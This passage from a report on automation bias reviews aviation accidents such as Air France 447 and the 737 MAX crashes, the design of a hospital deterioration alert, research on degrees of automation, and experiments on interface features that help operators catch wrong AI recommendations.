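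The pilots had not practised flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable speed readings. In their report, the French investigators cited this lack of training, the crew's failure to identify the stall, and how the cockpit presented information. They also observed, as Kahn and colleagues note, that a crew's actions in an emergency often reflect the culture and organisation they work in.

### The two 737 MAX crashes

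Lion Air flight 610 crashed on 29 October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 on 10 March 2019, killing 346 people in total. Both aircraft were Boeing 737 MAX 8s with new software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. Boeing had added it to help keep the aircraft stable and away from a stall. On both flights, a faulty sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high. MCAS relied on that one sensor, so it adjusted the tail to push the nose down, and did so again after the pilots countered it.

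The Lion Air pilots could feel the nose drop but could not know why, because their manuals did not describe MCAS. The same faulty sensor also caused conflicting speed and altitude readings and a stall warning that shook the control column. After the crash, Boeing told airlines how to respond to such a failure, so the Ethiopian crew had information that the Lion Air crew lacked.

Boeing assumed in its safety analysis that pilots would quickly recognise an unwanted nose-down movement and undo it by pulling back on the column and using the electric trim switches. If the movement continued, Boeing expected them to follow a memorised procedure and cut off power to the motor that moves the tail. Boeing had tested pilots' reactions in a simulator, but without the other warnings that a failed sensor would set off.

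Crews did only some of what Boeing had assumed they would do. On a Lion Air flight the day before the first crash, the pilots eventually cut off power to the motor that moves the tail and landed safely. The crew of flight 610 repeatedly trimmed against MCAS but never cut off the power. The Ethiopian pilots did cut it off, but by then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to move the tail by hand, and when they restored the power, MCAS pushed the nose down again. The US National Transportation Safety Board concluded, in a passage that Kahn and colleagues quote, that the responses on the three flights differed and did not match Boeing's assumptions.

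This mismatch was as much an error about people as about software. Boeing had in effect used the pilots as a safety device and estimated how well they would perform. An estimate based on a test with one clear symptom will probably be too optimistic about a flight on which several warnings compete for the crew's attention.

### Hard limits and pilot override

Airbus and Boeing disagree on how far automation should restrain a pilot. An Airbus has "hard" limits. The pilot can manoeuvre freely within them, but the flight computers do not carry out a command that would damage the structure or lead to loss of control. A Boeing has "soft" limits. The aircraft warns the pilot and resists, but she can override them. Kahn and colleagues reproduce a summary of the two philosophies, in which Airbus requires that automation not lead the aircraft out of its safe range, while Boeing gives the pilot final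 authority.

Hard limits help when the pilot is wrong and the computer has good data, for example if she pulls back too hard to avoid high ground, while an override helps when the computer is wrong and the pilot knows better. Kahn and colleagues observe that both manufacturers have good safety records and that neither approach is inherently better.

The Air France 447 and 737 MAX accidents suggest that knowing which rules apply at a given moment matters more than being able to override the automation. Airbus's protection against stalling depends on valid speed data. When Air France 447 lost that data, the flight controls changed mode and the protection was lost along with the autopilot, so an aircraft that normally could not be stalled became one that could. On the 737 MAX, pilots could override MCAS, but this was of limited use to a crew who did not know what they were overriding. Kahn and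 colleagues argue that, by failing to explain the change, Boeing may have violated its own principle of designing for pilots' past training and experience.

A design philosophy also gives pilots expectations about parts of the aircraft they have never studied in detail. A Boeing pilot has good reason to assume that pulling back on the column will override the automation. If one system works differently, her experience with the others makes the exception harder to recognise.

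### Do these accidents show automation bias?

Kahn and colleagues present the Airbus and Boeing accidents as a case study of how technical design can induce automation bias. They use "automation bias" to mean any tendency to rely too much on an automated system, which is broader than this report's definition. One way to test their claim is to ask whether a crew that trusted the automation less would have done better.

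| Accident | Did the crew rely on automation that was not protecting them? | What was missing or hard to notice? | Would less trust have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bangalore | Probably | The change of mode | Perhaps |
| Asiana 214 | Yes, to maintain airspeed | The autothrottle's hold mode | Yes |
| Air France 447 | No, the autopilot had shut off | Reliable speed data and a clear sign of the stall | No |
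| 737 MAX | No, the crews fought it | The cause of the nose-down movement | No |

Asiana 214 comes closest to complacency and an omission error. The pilots left the airspeed to the autothrottle even though the evidence that it was falling was directly in front of them. Still, the pilot's belief that the autothrottle would control the speed was reasonable given its usual behaviour, and a clear cockpit alert that nothing was controlling the speed might have corrected that belief in time.

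The crew of Air France 447 made nearly the opposite mistake. The computer correctly warned them of a stall, and they did not act on it. They needed a warning that stayed on for as long as the stall lasted, and practice in responding to it. Training them to be more sceptical of automation would not have helped, and might have given them another reason to doubt the warning.

In both 737 MAX crashes, the pilots resisted the automation from the start. The Lion Air crew's main problem was missing information. The Ethiopian crew also had to follow a procedure that became physically difficult at high speed. These problems call for full disclosure to pilots and engineering changes, such as having the software compare two sensors before it moves the tail. Unlike a warning about overreliance, these remedies don't depend on how the next crew behaves.

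These judgements rely partly on hindsight, since nobody can rerun an accident with a more sceptical crew. The test also does not capture a slower form of dependence. A pilot who checks good automation on every flight can still lose the skill of flying by hand over the years. Some analysts of Air France 447 worried that strong automatic protection had left pilots with too little practice at manual flying. Training for manual flight and for surprise is meant to address this problem.

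## How is a tool designed around its operator, and how much should it decide?

Boeing wrongly estimated how pilots would respond when MCAS pushed the nose down. User-centred design replaces such estimates with observation of real operators, including when the tool is wrong. Observation alone does not settle how much of the task the tool should perform, and researchers still disagree about that.

### Designing a deterioration alert

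Suppose a hospital wants software that warns nurses when a patient is becoming dangerously ill. Each ward has 30 beds, and staff record every patient's pulse, breathing and blood pressure every four hours.

The design team starts by watching people do the work. The written procedure is for staff to enter readings at the bedside, but the team finds that assistants on the night shift write them on paper and enter them in batches, up to an hour later. Nurses also often call a doctor because a patient seems confused, and the electronic chart has no field for confusion. If the team had relied on the written procedure, it might have built an alert that calculates risk from hour-old readings and displays it at a desk where nobody sits at night.

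Next, the team lists the decisions that the alert might affect and the evidence each one needs.

| Decision | Who makes it | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the readings now? | Nurse | The latest readings and their age |
| Call a doctor? | Nurse | Changes from this patient's usual readings, how the patient looks |
| Start treatment or move the patient to intensive care? | Doctor | An examination, blood results, the patient's wishes |

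A risk score alone might be enough for the first decision but is far from enough for the third. The software never receives some of the evidence, such as how the patient looks.

The team can now divide the work. Software can compare all 30 charts whenever a new reading arrives, which no nurse has time to do, but only a person can go and look at the patient. So the team has the software pick out worrying changes and leaves the staff to decide what to do and treat the patient. This division is only a first guess at how much to automate.

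The first prototype can be a set of paper screens and a rough program. Running the program on last year's records helps the team choose how sensitive to make the alert. Suppose staff on one ward take 180 sets of readings a day. A sensitive setting flags 10% of them and catches nine in ten of the patients who later deteriorated, while a stricter setting flags 3% and catches seven in ten. If a nurse needs ten minutes to check each alert, the sensitive setting takes three hours of nursing time a day and the stricter one takes 54 minutes. The sensitive setting is only better if the ward can spare the extra two hours. Otherwise nurses will skip some of the checks and may miss patients who are deteriorating.

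The team then tests the alert in simulation with nurses from the wards that will use it, including night and agency staff. The nurses also have other patients and phone calls to deal with. The team deliberately makes some of the alert's outputs wrong, so that it gives no warning about a patient who is deteriorating, warns about one who is well, or reports a low risk based on old readings. *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024) suggests that a list of the ways automation can fail would help testers find hazards at this stage. A second group of nurses looks after the same simulated patients without the alert. The team needs this comparison to tell whether the alert caused a nurse to miss a patient or she would have missed the patient anyway.

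Small tests can be falsely reassuring. Suppose 20 nurses each meet one silent failure, and all notice the patient the tool missed. If 14% of nurses would miss such a patient, there would still be about a 5% chance of this result, so the test is good evidence only against miss rates above 14%. The team can't fix this by showing each nurse ten failures, because she will be on her guard after the first. On a real ward, the first failure she meets may come after weeks of correct alerts.

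Suppose that six of the 20 nurses neglect a deteriorating patient because the alert shows a low risk based on readings that are five hours old. The team changes the software so that it gives no assessment when readings are overdue, and tests it again with nurses who haven't seen the first version. But if readings are often overdue at night, many patients will have no assessment, and nurses may stop paying attention when one is missing.

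After release, the team has to look for failures that the software does not record. The alert log omits patients who deteriorated without triggering an alert, so someone has to review cardiac arrests and emergency transfers to find them. False alarms are also hard to count, because when an alert leads to early treatment and the patient recovers, the log shows a warning followed by no deterioration, just as it would for a false alarm. The hospital can measure the alert's effect more fairly by introducing it on a few wards at a time, in random order, and comparing them with the wards still waiting for it.

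### Four stages of automation

In 2000, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens proposed a way to describe how much a machine does. They divided a task into four stages that a designer can automate separately.

| Stage | What automation does | In the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Information acquisition | Selects or highlights information | Marks abnormal readings |
| Information analysis | Combines information into an assessment | Reports probable sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection |
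| Decision selection | Recommends or chooses an action | Recommends antibiotics |
| Action implementation | Carries out the action | Orders the antibiotics |

Automation can also do more or less within a stage. For the decision stage, Wickens describes a range in which the machine suggests several actions, suggests one, acts unless a person vetoes it, or, at the top, acts with complete autonomy.

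The degree of automation rises when a machine reaches a later stage or does more within a stage. This is enough to rank many pairs of tools, but not all. For example, one alert might hide every patient except the three it rates most urgent, while another might show all 30 and offer five possible treatments for each. The first does more at an early stage and the second does a little at a late one, and there is no agreed way to say which is more automated.

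Designers can also automate more than they intended. In *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?*, Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke argue that AI decision support often replaces a person's analysis when its designers only meant to support it, which may leave the person passively supervising the tool. For example, an alert that opens with "probable sepsis" has already done the analysis, even if hospital policy says the nurse assesses the patient.

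In *From Augmentation to Symbiosis*, Tong (2026) explains that the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman treats automation and human control as separate dimensions. Shneiderman thinks more automation need not mean less control, and he wants designers to aim for a high level of both. A digital camera, for example, measures the light and steadies the image automatically but leaves the photographer in charge of the picture. The camera is an easy case, though, because a photographer sees the result at once and can try again. A nurse who overrules an alert may not find out for hours whether she was right, so she has control but gets little help in using it well.

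### The lumberjack effect

Many researchers believe that automating more of a task improves performance while the automation works but worsens it when the automation fails. They call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend it in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* with a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, which three of them co-wrote.

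Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so the meta-analysis used rankings. Within each experiment, it ranked the conditions by degree of automation and by result, treating results that did not differ significantly as ties. It then calculated the correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 if the result rises with every increase in automation and −1 if it falls with every increase.

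| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness (knowing what the system is doing) | 11 | −0.29 |

These correlations measure how consistently the results moved in one direction, but not how far they moved. A correlation of −0.34 could reflect a delay of two seconds or two minutes.

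The second row also covers only failures in which the automation stops completely and the operator has to do the task by hand. The meta-analysis counted following wrong advice as a sign of poor situation awareness instead, so its main evidence of harm comes from operators who had lost their aid. In the process-control experiment described earlier, a wrong diagnosis from the aid reduced accuracy much more than losing the aid did.

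Six experiments in the meta-analysis compared automation that analyses information with automation that selects an action. Across these experiments, the degree of automation had a correlation of +0.68 with performance while the automation worked and −0.90 after it failed. The proposed explanation is that people who choose their own actions keep a better grasp of the situation. The meta-analysis recommends that operators who may have to take over keep some part in both choosing and carrying out actions.

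The evidence for the figure of −0.90 is weaker than it looks, because only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and both came from the same Berlin laboratory. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012), which reports one of the two, found the harmful step elsewhere.

### Three versions of one aid

Manzey and colleagues had 56 engineering students supervise a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. The system ran itself until a valve or sensor failed. The student then had to work out what had gone wrong, order the right repair and keep conditions in the capsule stable by hand for the minute the repair took. Students also had two smaller jobs, including recording the carbon dioxide level every minute.

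One group of 14 students worked without an aid throughout. The other three groups had an aid only in the middle three of five 40-minute blocks. All three aids diagnosed faults. The second also listed what to do, and the third also carried out those steps once the student had confirmed the diagnosis. The aids diagnosed the first 18 faults correctly and the nineteenth incorrectly. The researchers had told the students that the aid could fail and warned them to check it.

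| | Diagnosis only | Diagnosis and recommended actions | Diagnosis, recommendations and execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to order the correct repair | 28.3 s | 28.5 s | 20.9 s |
| Time oxygen was out of range | 142.5 s | 137.6 s | 103.1 s |
| Students who followed the wrong diagnosis | 6 of 14 | 7 of 14 | 5 of 14 |

When the aids were right, students using them diagnosed almost every fault correctly, compared with about 91% for the unaided group. The third aid helped most. It kept the oxygen steadier because it operated the controls itself, but that doesn't explain why its users also ordered repairs sooner, since all three aids gave the same diagnoses.

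Part of the answer is that users of the third aid spent less time verifying the diagnosis than students who had the first aid. To verify the most complicated faults, students had to try a control action and see how the system responded, but users of the third aid often skipped this step. Manzey and colleagues suggest a carry-over effect, in which people who never had to operate the controls after a diagnosis also stopped operating them beforehand.

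In the last block, the students worked without the aid. All three groups could still diagnose faults, and did so faster than in the first block. Users of the first two aids had also become better at keeping the oxygen steady by hand, but users of the third had become slightly worse at this task, which their aid had done for them. This decline appeared when the aid carried out actions, but none was visible when it only recommended them. The meta-analysis places the critical step one stage earlier, but half of its evidence on breakdowns at that step comes from this experiment.

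The degree of automation made no significant difference to how many students followed the aid's wrong diagnosis. Of the 42 students with an aid, 18 followed it, while only one of the 14 without an aid misdiagnosed the same fault. With such small groups, a large difference between the aids could have gone undetected. Based on the table, the third aid could be up to 50 percentage points safer than the second, or up to 20 points more dangerous.

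Another, simpler reason to expect little difference is that all three aids presented the same wrong diagnosis. A hospital that removes "give antibiotics" from its alert but keeps "probable sepsis" should not expect fewer nurses to believe a mistaken diagnosis.

Recommendations can still do extra harm when the information behind them is wrong. Manzey and colleagues describe a 2001 experiment in which one aid told pilots whether ice had formed on the wing or the tail, and another also told them how to respond. When the information was wrong, pilots did worse with either aid than with none, and worst with the aid that recommended a response. In another experiment, which used essentially the same life-support task, the most automated aid acted by itself unless the operator vetoed it within a fixed time. Its users checked more than users of a less automated aid, perhaps because they could not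 save any time by agreeing quickly. Design details such as this fixed veto period may affect checking as much as the stage of automation does.

### Looking without seeing

Of the 18 students who followed the aid's wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. Students who caught the error slowed down when the readings contradicted the aid. Those who missed it spent no longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right.

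Manzey and colleagues ran a second experiment to find out what such students had noticed. All 88 students used the most automated aid. The researchers stopped the simulation as soon as a student accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis, then asked what the student had seen. Eleven students accepted it. Six of them had not opened all the necessary readings. Four had opened them all but could not correctly report what they had seen, and three of these remembered a normal nitrogen flow when the flow had been far too low. Only one knew about the contradictory evidence and followed the aid anyway.

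The numbers are small, but they matter for the last step of the design process. A hospital log might record that a nurse opened the patient's chart before dismissing an alert, but it cannot show whether she took in what it said.

The second experiment also supports testing how each nurse responds the first time the alert fails. Half the students had seen a wrong diagnosis from the aid at the start of the session. Two of those 44 followed the wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with nine of the 44 who had not seen one before. A design team that averaged each nurse's responses over several failures would therefore probably overestimate the alert's safety. Whether the aid had been right five times or 20 times before the final error made no significant difference, although both are short runs compared with months on a ward.

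### Nuclear control rooms

Students performed the tasks in 14 of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, looked for the same pattern among licensed nuclear operators in a full-plant simulator. Crews followed realistic procedures, either manually or with one of three degrees of automation from a computerised procedure system. Situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. Jamieson and Skraaning found no effect on workload or on performance during failures, and advised designers to apply results from simple tasks to complex work cautiously.

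Wickens and colleagues replied that the study had not properly tested the effect. Only eight crews took part, so a real difference in performance could easily have failed to reach statistical significance. The study also did not measure routine performance, so it could not show whether the benefits of automation outweighed its drawbacks. The researchers measured situation awareness by asking operators how important various plant readings were, but an operator can know that the position of a valve matters without knowing whether the valve is open. When asked directly, the crews reported feeling more "out of the loop" as automation increased, as the lumberjack effect predicts.

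These are good reasons not to conclude that trained crews are immune, but evidence that such crews are affected is still missing. Wickens and colleagues acknowledge that their meta-analysis contained few studies of real operators in realistic settings, and they call the question open. In one such study, air traffic controllers did better with an aid for detecting conflicts between aircraft than without it when the aid worked. There was weaker evidence that they did worse with it when it was unreliable.

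The two sides also disagree about what counts as a failure. In the nuclear study, a valve in the plant stuck while the procedure system kept working. Wickens and colleagues point out that a working aid could well help a crew deal with a stuck valve, and that the lumberjack effect concerns failures of the aid itself. Skraaning and Jamieson's *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024) uses three aviation events to argue against defining failure too narrowly.

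*Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024) argues that human-factors specialists should concentrate on how the interface conveys the automation's behaviour, both when it fails and when it performs as designed. The accidents in the previous section give this argument some support. On Asiana 214, the autothrottle worked as Boeing had designed it, and the pilots still lost track of their speed. An experiment in which the aid shuts down would not reproduce the crew's problem. Neither would an experiment in which a valve sticks but the aid keeps running and misleads no one.

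In an earlier exchange, Jamieson and Skraaning raised a more basic doubt. They argued that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, so researchers cannot reliably predict performance in complex systems from experimental data. If they are right, a hospital can't rely on a meta-analysis or a study of nuclear crews to choose the best degree of automation, and will have to test its own alert with its own nurses.

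Other evidence also favours high automation. Balfe and colleagues found in *Impact of Automation* that workload in a complex control task fell as automation increased, during both normal running and disruptions. Performance varied least between people at the highest level of automation. They also concluded that a middle level could bring much of the benefit, potentially with less cost and complexity.

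### Choosing a degree of automation

Whether the hospital's alert should recommend a treatment depends on how often it would be wrong. Suppose that when the alert is right, 90% of patients get the correct treatment in time if it only reports a risk, and 95% do if it also recommends what to do. When it is wrong, the figures are 70% and 40%. The recommendation adds 5 points in the first case and costs 30 in the second. If *w* is the share of cases in which the alert is wrong, the two versions do equally well when

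0.05 × (1 − *w*) = 0.30 × *w*,

which gives *w* = 0.05/0.35, or one in seven. Below that rate the recommendation helps more patients than it harms, and above it the reverse is true. If a wrong treatment is worse than a late one, the break-even rate is lower.

The hospital cannot treat these percentages as fixed. A more accurate alert gives nurses less reason to check it, so the 40% may fall. The error rate may also differ between patients, say 2% for adults with common infections and 25% for those who have just had surgery. The hospital could then show recommendations for the first group and only the readings and the risk for the second. But nurses would have to keep track of which version they were looking at, and switching modes like this can cause automation surprise.

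### Do people and AI do better together?

A hospital keeps a nurse in charge partly because it expects her to catch the alert's mistakes. But in meta-analyses described in Tong's general review of human-AI collaboration, people working with AI tend to do worse than the AI alone when making judgements or decisions. They tend to do better together when creating content or formulating problems.

In Manzey's first experiment, however, students with an aid did better than either unaided students or the aids alone. They diagnosed about 98% of the faults correctly, while unaided students managed about 91% and the aids alone would have managed 95%, or 18 of 19. Students with an aid got almost all of those 18 right, and 24 of the 42 also caught the one wrong diagnosis, while the rest followed it.

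The task probably explains much of this. The students had hours of training, and the readings clearly contradicted the wrong diagnosis. A student who checked carefully could overrule the aid when it was wrong and had little reason to overrule it when it was right. A doctor reading an ambiguous scan has no such clear evidence to check the aid against, so she may, like operator B in the earlier example, reject more right answers than wrong ones.

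The hospital's choice of comparison also matters, because a nurse with an alert can do better than a nurse without one and still do worse than the alert alone. That result would be a reason to improve the design or training, but not necessarily to remove the nurse, who examines the patient and notices things the software has no data on.

A hospital that already has an alert also needs to compare the new version with the old one on missed patients and harm. Laboratory and simulator studies can't fully provide that comparison. Manzey and colleagues compared three versions of an aid using students, and Jamieson and Skraaning compared four conditions using eight crews, but neither study followed a tool after it went into service.

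The hospital could make the comparison itself by switching wards to the new version in random order, but it would need many patients. If staff missed the deterioration of 2% of patients with the old alert and 1% with the new one, the hospital would need about 2,300 patients under each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. It would need more if its wards differed much from one another.

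## Which interface features help operators catch a wrong recommendation?

Skilled people often fail to notice when an automated recommendation is wrong. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, review 35 experiments from the past decade, including several with doctors. In one, Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists AI ratings of mammograms. When the rating was wrong, accuracy fell from 82% to 46% among the most experienced radiologists and from 80% to 20% among the least experienced. In another, Bond and colleagues showed doctors automated readings of heart traces. Wrong readings cut accuracy from 85% to 42% among cardiology fellows, who are training as specialists, and from 86% to 27% among the other doctors.

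Designers can try to help operators catch a wrong recommendation by changing when it appears, what comes with it and how easily the operator can check it. Most experiments on these changes used lay people online, whose mistakes cost them at most a small bonus. Experiments with professionals are more informative for a hospital or an airline, but there are fewer of them and many are small.

### Judging before seeing the advice

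An interface can require the operator to commit to her own answer before it shows the AI's. She will then have at least looked at the evidence, and she will notice if the AI disagrees. If she sees the AI's answer first, she may interpret all the evidence in light of it, because people tend to stay close to the first answer they see, which psychologists call anchoring.

In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) tested this idea with simulated judgements of guilt. They recruited 150 lay people in Spain online, who read witness statements in three criminal cases and rated the probability of guilt in each as high, medium or low. A fictitious AI system also gave a rating, which matched the statements in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third. Half the participants saw the AI's rating and confirmed or changed it before giving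 their own judgement. The other half judged first, then saw the rating and confirmed or changed it.

In the third case, 66% of those who judged before seeing the wrong rating were right, compared with 37% of those who saw it first. Most of this advantage disappeared once the first group saw the rating. Their accuracy fell to 43%, which was not significantly better than the other group's 34% at the same step.

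Of the 74 people who judged first, only 10 ended up agreeing with the AI, while 32 agreed with the witness statements and 32 settled on "medium". The AI's wrong rating seems to have hurt their judgments mostly by making them unsure.

A second experiment with 260 people and nine cases gave a similar result. About 31% of those who judged before seeing the AI's answer and 30% of those who saw it first were right in all three cases where the AI was wrong. Agudo and colleagues found no significant difference in how often the two groups sided with the AI's errors, although Romeo and Conti cite their work as evidence that people who see the AI's answer first are significantly more likely to do so.

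A first judgement may therefore be most useful when somebody else sees it. Agudo and colleagues suggest that the person should decide, the AI should offer a second opinion, and a third party should examine any disagreement. On a ward, the third party could be a senior doctor who sees both answers. Recording first judgements would also let the hospital measure how often its staff switch from a right answer to a wrong one. This is the strict measure of over-reliance, and it is hard to get outside a laboratory without such records.

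Judging first is one of several cognitive forcing functions, features that interrupt a quick decision and push the person to think. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three of them online with 199 lay participants. Participants looked at a picture of a meal, picked out the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a substitute. A simulated AI misidentified the ingredient in a quarter of the questions. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to give their own answer, wait 30 seconds or click a button before seeing either.

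| Identifying the ingredient | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Advice with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right answers when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of the AI's errors that people corrected, but they still did much worse on those questions than people who had no AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed. Judging from the averages, when the AI was right, people answered about 67% of questions correctly with forcing and 72% without, which cancelled most of the gain. Forcing is therefore worth using only if following wrong advice does more harm than rejecting correct advice. The three kinds of forcing did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer one.

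Buçinca and colleagues report that people gave the least favourable ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, though the evidence for this is mixed. Participants found the forcing designs significantly more complex, but their average trust (3.7 out of 5, compared with 3.9) and willingness to use the system often (3.6, compared with 3.8) were not significantly lower. There is clearer evidence that people who trusted and liked a system more tended to do worse when it was wrong. A hospital that picks whichever design its nurses prefer may therefore pick the less safe one.

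Forcing may also help some people more than others. Among participants who enjoy effortful thinking, the share who got both the ingredient and its substitute right despite wrong advice rose from 2% to 11%. Among the rest, it rose from 3% to 6%, which was not a significant change. Both groups gained by a similar amount on the simpler task of identifying the ingredient.

The results from professionals are less encouraging. Romeo and Conti describe a study by Cabitza and colleagues of 12 radiologists and 44 cardiologists. Seeing the AI's answer first improved their diagnoses but made them more likely to follow the AI when it was wrong. When they judged first, some stuck to their initial answer, and others trusted the AI too much after it agreed with them.

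An AI's agreement with a wrong answer caused the same trouble in a live trivia tournament. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 expert players whose teams agreed on an answer, then saw suggestions from two AI teammates before giving a final one. Teams seldom abandoned a right answer for a wrong suggestion (1.7%) and somewhat more often failed to adopt a right one (3.9%). But when one AI agreed with a team's wrong answer, the team failed to adopt the other AI's correct suggestion 64.5% of the time. No group saw the AI suggestions first, so the study cannot show whether answering before seeing them kept over-reliance low.

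The main drawback of judging first is that the operator has to do the whole task every time, so the AI saves her no work. This may be acceptable for reading a scan, but an air-defence crew has no time to form its own view before it sees a missile warning. Time pressure also makes people rely more on the AI's answer. In an experiment with 40 people, summarised by Romeo and Conti, Cao and colleagues found that people stayed closer to the AI's answer when they had less time for the final decision. They trusted their own judgement more when they had longer to look before seeing the AI's answer.

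### Explanations

An explanation meant to expose bad reasoning is usually also an argument for the recommendation. For *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), Bansal, Wu and colleagues recruited 1,626 online workers to judge whether beer and book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law school admission test. The AI was about as accurate as an unaided person. Everyone who worked with it saw its recommendation and confidence, and some also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation usually highlighted the words that most supported the AI's answer.

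On the beer reviews, people were right 89% of the time when the AI showed its confidence but no explanation, and 88% when it also explained its answer. The AI alone was right 84% of the time and unaided people 82%, so people working with the AI did better than either alone, but the explanation didn't improve accuracy. It made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was right. On both the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the AI's answer reduced people's accuracy when the AI was wrong.

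An explanation can make a wrong recommendation harder to catch. Suppose a review opens with praise and ends with a complaint. If the AI calls it positive and highlights the praise, a reader may never reach the complaint. For the logic questions, the researchers wrote a supporting argument for every option, including the wrong ones, and a well-written argument can make a wrong answer sound reasonable.

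The book reviews were a partial exception. People did about 5% better on the cases the AI got wrong when it explained its answer. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could easily see these errors and so learned to discount the AI. They also tested a version that argued for the second most likely answer whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed with the AI less in those cases, but their accuracy did not improve significantly, perhaps because suspecting an answer is easier than finding the right one. Users still liked this version when an expert had written the explanations. On the beer reviews, 70% said the AI's help was useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence.

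*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) argues that explanations fail when checking them takes about as much effort as doing the task. In five experiments, 731 people recruited online solved mazes with a simulated AI. Explanations reduced over-reliance when the maze was harder but not when it was easy, and the reduction was larger when the explanation was easier to check. People also relied less on wrong advice when a right answer paid more.

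An explanation may help operators catch a wrong recommendation if it lets them check the answer without doing the whole task themselves. If an aid draws its proposed route through a maze, a person can see whether the line crosses a wall without solving the maze. But if an aid highlights words in a review, she still has to read the rest to know whether those words represent the whole.

Medical explanations vary in how easily staff can check them. A nurse can check "blood pressure 85/50 at 06:10" against the monitor in seconds, but she has no practical way to check "high risk, based on 43 variables". Even with an explanation she can check, a diagnosis is rarely as easy to verify as a route through a maze, because it can be wrong when the blood pressure is correct.

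Experiments with clinicians give little evidence that the usual kinds of explanation help people catch an AI's mistakes. In their review, Romeo and Conti report that heat maps, which colour the areas that most influenced the AI, helped radiologists only when the AI was right. When it was wrong, the maps tended to encourage over-diagnosis, although the 92 radiologists' overall results did not differ significantly between groups. Among 220 psychiatrists choosing antidepressants, very simple explanations were the most misleading when the AI was wrong. Complex explanations, however, add to the reader's workload. Romeo and Conti conclude that explanations may make a system more acceptable but often fail to improve decisions. Their review excluded conference papers, and so left out the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, which had similar results.

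The trivia tournament offers some evidence that checkable explanations help skilled people too. Gor and colleagues found that explanations citing specific clues in the question, which players could check against the question itself, helped teams abandon wrong answers 12% more often. However, players also trusted explanations for superficial reasons, such as containing quotations, while coherent reasoning was a better sign that the AI was right.

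### Displayed confidence

A confidence display can help an operator decide which recommendations to check. Confidence is calibrated if the AI is right in 80% of the cases where it reports 80% confidence. In each set of 50 reviews used by Bansal and colleagues, the AI was wrong on one of the 25 it was most confident about and on seven of the other 25. An operator who checked only the less confident half would see seven of the eight errors. The eighth would be harder to catch because the AI's high confidence would give her a reason not to check it.

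The researchers had to correct the AI's confidence scores to get this result, because the scores were poorly calibrated, as is common with neural networks. Even well-calibrated scores help only if people act on them. In the experiment on meals, Buçinca and colleagues showed one group the AI's confidence whenever it was low. This group did not do significantly better than people who saw only the explanation.

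A miscalibrated confidence score can be worse than no score, because it directs the operator's attention to the wrong cases. If an alert shows 95% confidence for patients who have just had surgery but is right for only 75% of them, a nurse who follows the display will skip the patients who most need a second look.

Confidence scores can also be right on average but useless when the operator and the AI disagree. Suppose an AI reports 90% confidence in each of 100 cases and is right in 90 of them, so its confidence is perfectly calibrated overall. In 80 cases the operator had already reached the same answer, and both were right. In the other 20 they disagreed, and the AI was right in 10. Those 20 are the only cases where the score could change her mind, and if she defers to the AI each time, she will be wrong in half of them.

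When humans and AI disagreed in the trivia tournament, choosing an answer by the AI's reported confidence worked little better than chance, according to Gor and colleagues. In one example, the question was which element is midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. One AI answered carbon with 93% confidence, and the other answered nitrogen, which was correct, with 87%. Different designers had built the two systems, so a player had no reason to think their percentages meant the same thing.

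Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, argue that language models cannot reliably express how uncertain they are, and that people mistake fluent writing for reliable content. A hospital that wants to display confidence should therefore test it on its own patients, and look separately at the cases where staff and the AI disagreed.

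### Access to the raw evidence

A summary is quick to read because it leaves out detail, but that detail might reveal an error. *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 93 people chose job applicants with the help of an AI dashboard. Some saw a single score for how well each applicant matched the job, while others saw separate scores for education, skills and personality.

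People who checked more chose more suitable applicants, but this is only a correlation, and careful people may both check more and choose better. Those who saw the single score spent less time on that part of the dashboard, but their decisions were no worse, as Romeo and Conti note. The experiment therefore suggests that showing detail encourages checking, but not yet that it improves decisions. Unlike a recruiter reading an application, a control-room operator in an emergency also cannot take her time.

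Showing the evidence can help only operators who have not already taken it in. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* distinguishes weak automation bias, in which people do not consult easily available contrary evidence, from strong automation bias, in which they know of the evidence and follow the machine anyway. In Manzey's life-support experiment, only one student knowingly followed the aid against the evidence, which suggests that the strong form is rare.

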